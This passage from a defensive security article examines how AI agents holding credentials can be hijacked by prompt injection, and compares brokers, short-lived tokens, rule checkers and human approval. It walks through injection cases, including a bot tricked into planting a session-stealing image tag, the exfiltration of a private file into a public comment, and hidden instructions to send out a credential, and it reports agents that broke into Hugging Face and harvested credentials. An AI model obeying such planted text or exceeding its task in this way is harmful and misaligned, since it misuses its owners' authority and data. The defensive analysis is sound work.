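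By default, the agent also has authenticated read access, so the design withholds only write access. GitHub's documents differ on how well the read-only token is protected. *Under the hood* places it with the tool server, while the October specification allows the agent's own process to hold one, and a token in that process can leak. The developer could remove the read access by fetching the bugs in a separate job, leaving out the tool server and giving the agent's job no permissions. GitHub offers the no-permissions setting for workflows that only process data.

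Owners can also weaken the design by passing secrets to the agent's tools, giving its job direct write access or adding jobs of their own. The checks on proposals don't cover any of these. The `id-token: write` permission is easy to misread. It lets a workflow request short-lived tokens for outside cloud services, but doesn't allow changes to the repository. An owner who grants it should make sure the agent's commands can't request those tokens. Owners can check the agent's actual permissions in the compiled workflow file, which lists them for each job.

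### Leaving the last step to a person

The developer can make the final job wait for approval by naming reviewers in GitHub's settings. The job starts only after one of them approves. GitHub's servers enforce the wait, so nothing the agent writes can bypass it. The job then makes the change with its own token, as before.

For organizations that don't let automated jobs open pull requests, GitHub suggests a stricter arrangement in which the agent posts its changed lines in an issue or comment and a programmer applies them by hand. The programmer uses her own login, so no automated job needs permission to change the code.

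The same arrangement works outside programming. An accountant could export a folder of invoices, have an agent prepare a list of payments from it, and enter the payments at the bank herself. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice might get a false payment onto the list, but the accountant could still catch it before entering it. If she copies 200 payments a day without comparing them with the company's orders, her step adds delay but little safety.

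### What the owner gives up

Even live data can be out of date by the time the final job acts. If the developer closes a bug while the agent is drafting a comment on it, the job may post the comment anyway, because no check in the specification covers whether the bug is still open.

The agent also can't react to the results of its own changes. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together*, a guide for developers, explains that GitHub's system carries out changes only at the end of a workflow, so a step that depends on one of them has to go in a separate workflow. As a partial remedy, GitHub lets the agent give a planned issue a temporary ID and refer to it in later proposals, and the final job fills in the real issue number. The agent can therefore link two new issues, but it can't open a pull request, read a reviewer's reply and revise the code in the same run.

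The owner has to decide in advance which kinds of change the agent may propose. If a task needs another kind, the agent can report that a tool is missing, and the owner can add it for next time. Every change also has to wait for the agent to finish, for the threat check and perhaps for a reviewer.

None of this matters much when all the material exists at the start and the result is a report or a few changes, as when an agent sorts new issues or proposes a bug fix. In September, GitHub (2026) described an agent that audits the documentation of its code every day and files an issue listing what is missing. It found six problems on 2 September and three on 6 September, and GitHub reports five successful runs in a row. This is a company's account of its own product, but the task suits the design because documentation doesn't change much while the agent reads it and nobody is waiting for the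 issue.

A customer-service agent is poorly suited to working without authenticated access because it may have to look up an order, ask the customer a question and then issue a refund, with each step depending on the last reply. A travel assistant needs current prices from several airlines and hotels, and a fare may be gone before a reviewer approves it. Agents like these need a broker or a short-lived token for at least part of their work. The travel assistant could still do research on public pages and leave the booking to the traveller.

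### Secrets in the copy

A copy can contain secrets that nobody meant to give the agent. If a user has pasted a password into a bug report, a script that downloads the whole report also gives the agent the password. In GitHub's system, the job also uploads the folder that scripts use to pass files to the agent, so the password ends up in storage too.

GitHub's specification describes its search for credential-like text as only moderately effective, so fetching less data is more reliable. For example, a script that saves only titles and labels can't copy a password from a comment.

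A hijacked agent can also attack a more privileged program through the files it passes to it. To propose a code change, the agent edits files in a folder, and a program that holds a GitHub token later runs Git there. Git reads settings from the folder, including some that name other programs for Git to run. A hijacked agent could add such a setting to run its own code where the token is held. GitHub's defences include inspecting the folder with a Git command that doesn't run those programs, and trusting the folder only after checking its repository against the owner's list. According to another part of the specification, the program that records the agent's proposals has no access to GitHub's interface, which seems inconsistent with the same program holding a token.

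Shared caches carry a similar risk, as Cline's release job showed. GitHub therefore keeps separate caches for runs with different levels of trust, so a run that reads text from strangers can't leave files for a more trusted one.

### Harmful proposals that pass

A proposal can have the right format, stay within every limit and still do damage. Microsoft found such an attempt in a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an AI bot could search and read files and open pull requests. An attacker opened an issue that asked for "diagnostic telemetry" and told the bot which file to change. The bot added an invisible image tag to a documentation page and proposed the change. If a maintainer had accepted it, the site would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers and sent their login sessions to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which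 instructions worked.

Microsoft doesn't say that this bot used GitHub Agentic Workflows, but owners of those workflows can also permit pull requests. The final job cleans text such as titles and comments, but a patch is code, so stopping a bad one depends mostly on the threat check and the person who reviews the pull request. The AI agent that runs the threat check uses the same engine as the first agent by default and reads material that the attacker has influenced, so instructions that fool the first agent may fool this one too. Owners can add conventional security scanners to this step. These aren't vulnerable to prompt injection, but they detect only the faults they have rules for.

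A permitted comment can also carry private data. In *GitLost*, Levi got an agent with read access to a private repository to publish a file from that repository in a comment on a public issue. *Agentic Workflows*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a defence that labels data by secrecy. Once an agent has read private data, it can write only to places with at least the same secrecy label. The October specification includes a rule of this kind, on by default, that restricts the flow of private data to public places. Owners can turn the rule off unless they compile the workflow in strict mode.

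GitHub also filters what agents read. In public repositories, agents by default see only content from owners, members and collaborators, which would keep out an issue written by a stranger. Issue triage is among the first uses GitHub suggests for the system, but an agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read strangers' issues, so its owner must turn the filter off.

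## What an attacker can still do when the agent holds no key

Suppose the developer has moved her GitHub token into a broker, so her agent holds no credential that GitHub would accept. A stranger opens an issue containing hidden instructions to close every bug report about security. The agent reads the issue and follows the instructions, and the broker attaches the token to each request because the developer allows her agent to close issues. GitHub closes the reports, and the stranger has used the developer's authority without seeing the token.

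This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that legitimately has that authority into doing it for them.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept its own statistics file in SYSX, so staff had allowed it to write to any file there.

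The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, itself and the user, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. It wrote to a file the user had named, using its own permission.

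The obvious fixes had problems. The compiler could have refused all file names in SYSX, but some users might have had legitimate access to files there. It could have refused only the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and programmers would have had to update the compiler whenever someone added one. Tymshare let programs state which of two authorities they were using, but then found that some programs needed more than two.

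Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it, and so could not give one to the compiler.

### Why an agent is easier to confuse

In the developer's case, the stranger's text determines which issues the agent tries to close, and the broker supplies the permission. The broker can check whether the agent may close issues, but the request looks the same whether the instruction came from the developer or the stranger.

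Capabilities help less here than with the compiler. The compiler handled its statistics and the user's output in different parts of its code, so a programmer could connect each part to the right authority. A language model reads the developer's instructions and the stranger's issue in the same context. Even if the agent held a separate capability for each, the model would still choose which to use, and the stranger's text could influence that choice.

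In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can do the worst thing the agent's tools allow. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the person instructing the agent lacks permission for the requested action. In its example, an employee who can't open the personnel database asks the company's agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which can open it, provides them. Having the agent act with the employee's permissions prevents this. It doesn't protect against the stranger's issue, because the developer's agent already acts with her permissions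 and she is allowed to close her own bugs.

### Four sources of harm

A careless agent can do damage without any attacker. It might print a key while debugging, or misunderstand a request to close duplicate bug reports and close 40 that aren't duplicates. If a broker holds the service key, the agent can't print it, but it can still close the wrong reports as easily as before.

An attacker can hijack an agent through text, and how often this happens depends on the wording. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) summarizes Mellafe Zuvic's tests of attacks that present a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. One model, GLM-4.7, attempted the action in 28% of trials when the instruction was crude and in every trial when it was more plausible. In a separate comparison of 27 models, cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted it 60.3% of the time on average, compared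 with 18.9% for flagship models, although both groups included models with high rates. These are attempts in a sandbox using one researcher's set of attacks, so they don't predict how often real attacks succeed. But an owner who tests her agent only with crude instructions may underestimate the risk.

A model that protects keys may still misuse its tools. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested instructions planted in the files that agents use for standing instructions and saved preferences, with ten trials of each attack. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never gave away credentials, but attempts to make agents use a tool without authorization had a high success rate on every model except the older GPT-5.2. The two attacks used different files, so the comparison isn't exact, but the results are a reason not to treat a model's refusal to reveal a key as evidence that it will refuse other harmful requests.

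A malicious package in the agent runtime can send its own requests to the broker without having to persuade the model, and it can read every reply. The broker may be unable to distinguish these requests from the agent's. The package can also bypass or alter any safeguard in the same process. *Agent Authenticator* lists such safeguards among its four classes of credential failure, because whatever takes over the agent can take them over too. The other three are secrets that any program in the runtime can read, permissions that are too broad, and services that can't distinguish an agent's actions from its owner's.

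Finally, an agent can exceed its task without being told to. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and harvested credentials, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Filtering hostile text doesn't help when an agent exceeds its task on its own. The limits have to be outside the agent and cover credentials its owner never meant it to find.

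### One company's threat ratings

The ratings given earlier for pasted keys and excess permissions come from a list of eight threats that Kenney and colleagues scored with and without their employer's credential vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Prompt injection in material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
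| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Badly configured connection | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the runtime | 20 | 4 |

These numbers are the researchers' judgements and only rank the threats, so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that the risk of prompt injection has roughly halved.

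The order is plausible, though. The three threats rated 4 all involve a key in a place the vault keeps keys out of. Token reuse still scores 8, probably because the vault doesn't shorten a token's life, so a copy that leaks some other way keeps working. Prompt injection scores 12 because the attacker can still steer what the agent does. That score may be too low for an agent with powerful tools. An attacker who wants to delete data doesn't need the key if the vault allows deletions.

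### One issue, seven designs

Suppose the developer's agent sorts new issues in a public repository by adding labels and posting comments. It has a shell and can send web requests. An attacker opens an issue with instructions, hidden in an HTML comment, for the agent to send its credential to the attacker's server and then delete an old branch.

To compare the seven designs fairly, we assume that the model obeys and that the code host supports them all. The agent can access everything in the repository, except in the narrow-key and no-access designs. The broker checks only which host the agent is calling, as some commercial brokers do.

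With a static key, the attacker receives a copy that works from anywhere until someone revokes it, and the agent deletes the branch.

Daily rotation limits how long the copy works. By the earlier calculation, an attacker who needs five minutes to start using a key could use it for about 12 hours on average. If the agent reads the same issue again after the rotation, it sends the new key too. Rotation doesn't protect the branch, because the agent always has a current key.

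If the key only grants access to issues, the code host rejects requests to delete the branch. The attacker can still use the copied key to close bug reports, or rewrite the agent's instructions so that it closes them.

An attacker who copies a five-minute token has at most five minutes to use it. That may be too little time for a person who checks the server once a day, but a program that uses each token as soon as it arrives could download the repository. The agent can delete the branch while its own token is valid.

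An attacker who copies a key-bound token can't use it to make new requests if the private key that signs them is held in a separate process. But if the attacker tricks the agent into asking to delete a branch, that request still gets a valid signature.

When a broker holds the real key, the agent can leak only a placeholder to an attacker. But if the attacker gets the agent to ask the code host to delete a branch, the broker attaches the real key to the request and the host deletes the branch.

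In the no-access design, a script saves each new issue to a file, the agent writes a suggested label and comment to another file, and the developer applies them herself. No program will carry out an instruction to delete a branch. The attacker can only try to trick her into applying a bad suggestion, such as marking a genuine security report as a duplicate.

| Design | Can the attacker copy the key? | Can the attacker use it later from elsewhere? | Can the attacker misuse the access during the session? |
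|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | Yes | Yes, until someone revokes it | Yes |
| Key rotated daily | Yes | Yes, until the next rotation | Yes |
| Narrow key | Yes | Yes, but only on issues | Yes, but only on issues |
| Short-lived token | Yes | For up to five minutes | Yes |
| Key-bound token | The token, but not the private key | No | Yes |
| Broker | No | No | Yes, within the broker's rules |
| No access | No | No | No, but a bad suggestion may reach the developer |

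Only the narrow key and the no-access design reduce misuse during the session. The owner can combine most of these measures, for example by having a broker hold a short-lived token that grants access only to issues.

An attacker may not need the key to get lasting access. If the broker lets the agent add collaborators to the repository, one request can give the attacker's own account permanent access.

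### Checking each action

An owner can limit misuse by having ordinary code, rather than a language model, check each action against fixed rules. Choosing the agent's tools isn't enough. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building agents, and of the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent gets, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as the account that will receive a payment, are ones the owner has authorized. Developers have to add that check themselves.

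Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a tool that changes the account where a simulated shop receives its money. A simulated hijacked model sent a request to switch payments to the attacker's account. LangChain made the change because the tool existed and the request had the right format. He then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a program he wrote, which blocked it because the new account wasn't on the owner's list.

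ScopeGate makes these checks in order:

1. The tool is on the owner's list.
2. Restricted values, such as accounts and web addresses, are on their own lists.
3. For payments and refunds, the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the owner requires it, the request has a trusted identifier that helps prevent repeats.
5. ScopeGate refuses anything that hasn't passed, including any request that causes an error.

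The program blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal and could try again. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. In an earlier version, the third check used a simple comparison with the ceiling, which let through "not a number", a special value in programming languages. Mellafe Zuvic found this flaw with his own tests and fixed it. However, he also wrote the 48 attempts, so other people may come up with different ones.

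The rules must not come from the model. If the agent could add accounts to the approved list, an instruction that changed the account in the request could also add the new account to the list. This applies even when the model only helps write the rules beforehand.

Where the check runs also matters. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate inside the agent's application, which suits his assumption that the attacker controls text but not code. A malicious package in the same application could skip ScopeGate and call the service directly if it could read the key. If the broker holds the key and enforces the rules, the same rules apply to the package's calls as to the agent's.

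The rules could let the developer's agent apply only five labels, and only to the issue that started the job. That would stop the agent from deleting a branch or closing old bugs. But such rules can't be used to screen free text for false claims, because a comment that wrongly calls a serious flaw harmless has the same format as an honest one.

The rules get more complicated when one agent gives work to another. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) turns the user's authorization into permissions that specify a purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and how far agents may pass the work on. A program outside the model checks every movement of data. If the user withdraws a permission, the permissions derived from it stop working too. The system scored 10 out of 10 on cases of withdrawn permissions and of data rules broken within a single tool, where it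 did better than fixed lists. Tran-Truong and colleagues still recommend combining it with a check on the content sent to permitted destinations.

### Limiting volume and destination

Actions that are harmless individually can do serious damage in large numbers. The ceiling in ScopeGate's published procedure applies to each call, so with a ceiling of $100, a hijacked agent could still pay out $50,000 by making 500 refunds. The owner therefore also needs a limit on the daily total.

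*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker with limits of this kind. The broker gives each permission an expiry time and a maximum number of calls, and limits the size of requests and command output. It can also require the body of a request to follow a fixed format. When the agent runs a command on another machine, the broker compares that machine's cryptographic key with a stored copy, so an attacker can't substitute another machine with the same name.

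Normal use is a good guide to the right limit. If the developer's agent labels about 20 issues a day, a daily limit of 30 will rarely interfere with its work. An attacker who tried to relabel a thousand old issues could then change at most 30 before she could investigate. A daily limit does not stop an attack that needs only one action, such as emailing out the customer list.

An owner can address that kind of attack by limiting where the agent can send information. The agent could be allowed to email only people inside the company, or to post comments only on the issue it is handling. These rules are harder to write for a customer-service agent that replies to whoever wrote to it, because an attacker who writes to the agent is also a permitted recipient. The owner then has to limit what the agent can read while it writes the reply, for example to the orders of the customer it is answering.

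Refused requests are useful warnings of an attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually need several attempts to refine their instructions. If the developer's labelling agent asks to delete a branch, she has good reason to stop it and check what it has just read. But attackers can practise elsewhere, so the owner may see only the attempt that works. Microsoft believes one attacker practised on a copy of a documentation project.

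### Asking a person

Some actions vary too much for fixed rules, and mistakes in them can do serious harm. Kenney and colleagues recommend human approval for money transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, changes to permissions, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive calls. The developer might, for example, approve each request to close a bug but let label changes go through automatically.

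Approval works only while people pay attention. Someone who sees hundreds of reasonable requests learns to expect another one. Hartman rates approval fatigue as a high-severity threat to his broker design and proposes several remedies:

- a limit on how many approvals an agent can request in a given time
- a warning when the pattern of requests changes
- a compulsory pause after a certain number of approvals in a row
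- occasional harmless requests made to look suspicious, to test whether the approver notices

He concedes that technical measures can't fully solve the problem, and he gives no measurements of how well they work. A limit on requests could delay legitimate work, which would tempt the owner to approve whole categories in advance. He also recommends sending each request to the person responsible for the agent, which is probably more useful because that person knows what the agent should be doing.

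In Hartman's design, a hijacked agent can still try to persuade a human approver. Hartman says the design entirely removes the risk from persuasive but false reasons because the broker ignores them, but when the broker refers a request to a person, that person sees the agent's reason along with the action and its scope. It would be safer to show the approver the exact recipient, amount or file from the request the broker is about to send, and to label the agent's explanation as unverified or leave it out.

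A hijacked agent can also avoid the approver by making requests that look routine enough for automatic approval. An attacker who can't get one large export approved might try many small ones. Volume limits therefore have to cover automatically approved requests too.

Even an attentive approver may not know enough to decide. A request to close issue 41 as a duplicate of issue 12 looks ordinary, but the developer has to read both issues to know whether it is correct. Approval protects her most when requests are rare and each one shows her what she needs to check.

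### Separating instructions from data

The other controls limit what a hijacked agent can do. Researchers have also tried to stop untrusted text from steering the agent in the first place.

Web developers solved a similar problem with SQL injection, the kind of flaw that let strangers run database commands through LiteLLM's gateway. The standard remedy is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. David C warns that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that ordinary programs enforce the boundary between instructions and data with access checks and fixed sequences of steps, while an agent often has only a sentence in its prompt to mark which text to trust.

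Marking untrusted text, for instance with tags, makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences, including a marking method, by adapting to each one. David C also advises against relying on lists of banned phrases, since an attacker can always reword an instruction.

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL that relies less on the model's judgement. As Kenney and colleagues describe it, CaMeL uses only the user's trusted request to work out the steps and how data should move between them. It then checks each tool call against a policy. If the developer asks the agent to label new issues, the steps might be to read an issue, choose a label from her list and apply it. Text in the issue could affect which label the agent chooses, but it couldn't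 add a step that deletes a branch.

Planning the steps beforehand works best when the user's request determines them. If the developer asks her agent to read a bug report and do whatever is needed to fix the bug, the agent's next steps have to depend on the report. A plan made beforehand would either leave out necessary steps or allow so many that an attacker could misuse them.

Later work has tried to define more precisely what such a design should achieve. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if, under prompt injection, it reveals nothing that the reference agent wouldn't.

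Suppose a user asks her agent to tell a sender whether she is free on Friday. The reference agent answers "yes" whether or not she has a medical appointment on Thursday, so the sender can't distinguish a calendar with the appointment from one without it. If hidden instructions in the sender's email make the real agent mention the appointment, the sender can distinguish them, and the agent fails the test. Telling the sender about Friday doesn't count against the agent, because the user asked for that.

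The paper uses this comparison instead of a list of permitted disclosures, which someone would have to write for each task and which wouldn't show what the prompt injection added. The definition concerns leaks of the user's data, so it doesn't by itself cover damage such as a deleted branch.

David C also passes on a simpler rule from a discussion between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. On GitHub, a stranger can usually comment on a public issue but can't close other people's issues or delete a branch, so the developer's agent shouldn't be able to do either after reading a stranger's issue.

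The agent's main job is to add labels, which a stranger normally can't do. The developer could make a small exception by having a separate program accept one label from a fixed list. A hijacked agent could use that exception only to choose the wrong label.

### Tests of agents behind brokers

No benchmark published in 2026 appears to compare how often prompt injection makes an agent misuse its access when it connects through a broker with how often this happens when it holds its own key. Kenney and colleagues call such a test the most valuable extension of their study and suggest running an existing set of attacks, such as AgentDojo, against an agent connected to their vault. AgentDojo contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests.

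Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. In tests with prompts designed to make the agent reveal an API key used for web requests, both comparison systems leaked the key in every trial and CapSeal never did. None of the three systems leaked the keys used to log in to other machines.

The researchers also tried to make each agent use its credentials for a host, path or command outside its permissions. None of the systems did so in any trial, not even the two without a broker, so the result can't show whether CapSeal reduces misuse. The test also wouldn't have counted a harmful request to a permitted address, which is the usual mistake of a confused deputy.

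CapSeal's timings are more informative. Its checks added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a remote command. The servers were local, so these figures leave out the delay of sending traffic through a distant broker, but they suggest that the checks themselves take very little time.

*APort Vault* (2026) tests misuse more directly, using payments in a simulated bank. It repeats the same attack under different controls around the model and records whether a payment goes through. At its fifth level, the agent has no permission to make payments, and its prompt tells the model to call the transfer tool anyway because a guard will intercept the call. The result at that level therefore measures the guard, not how easily an attacker could fool the model. The paper attributes its zero result to a correctly configured set of rules for a clearly defined action, and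 doesn't claim that the result extends to stolen data, running code or work passed between agents.

The leak rates from the phishing tests by Ahmed and colleagues don't apply to an agent behind a broker either. In those tests, the agent can read a "vault" of account details and has to decide where to send them. A broker would make that decision in fixed code.
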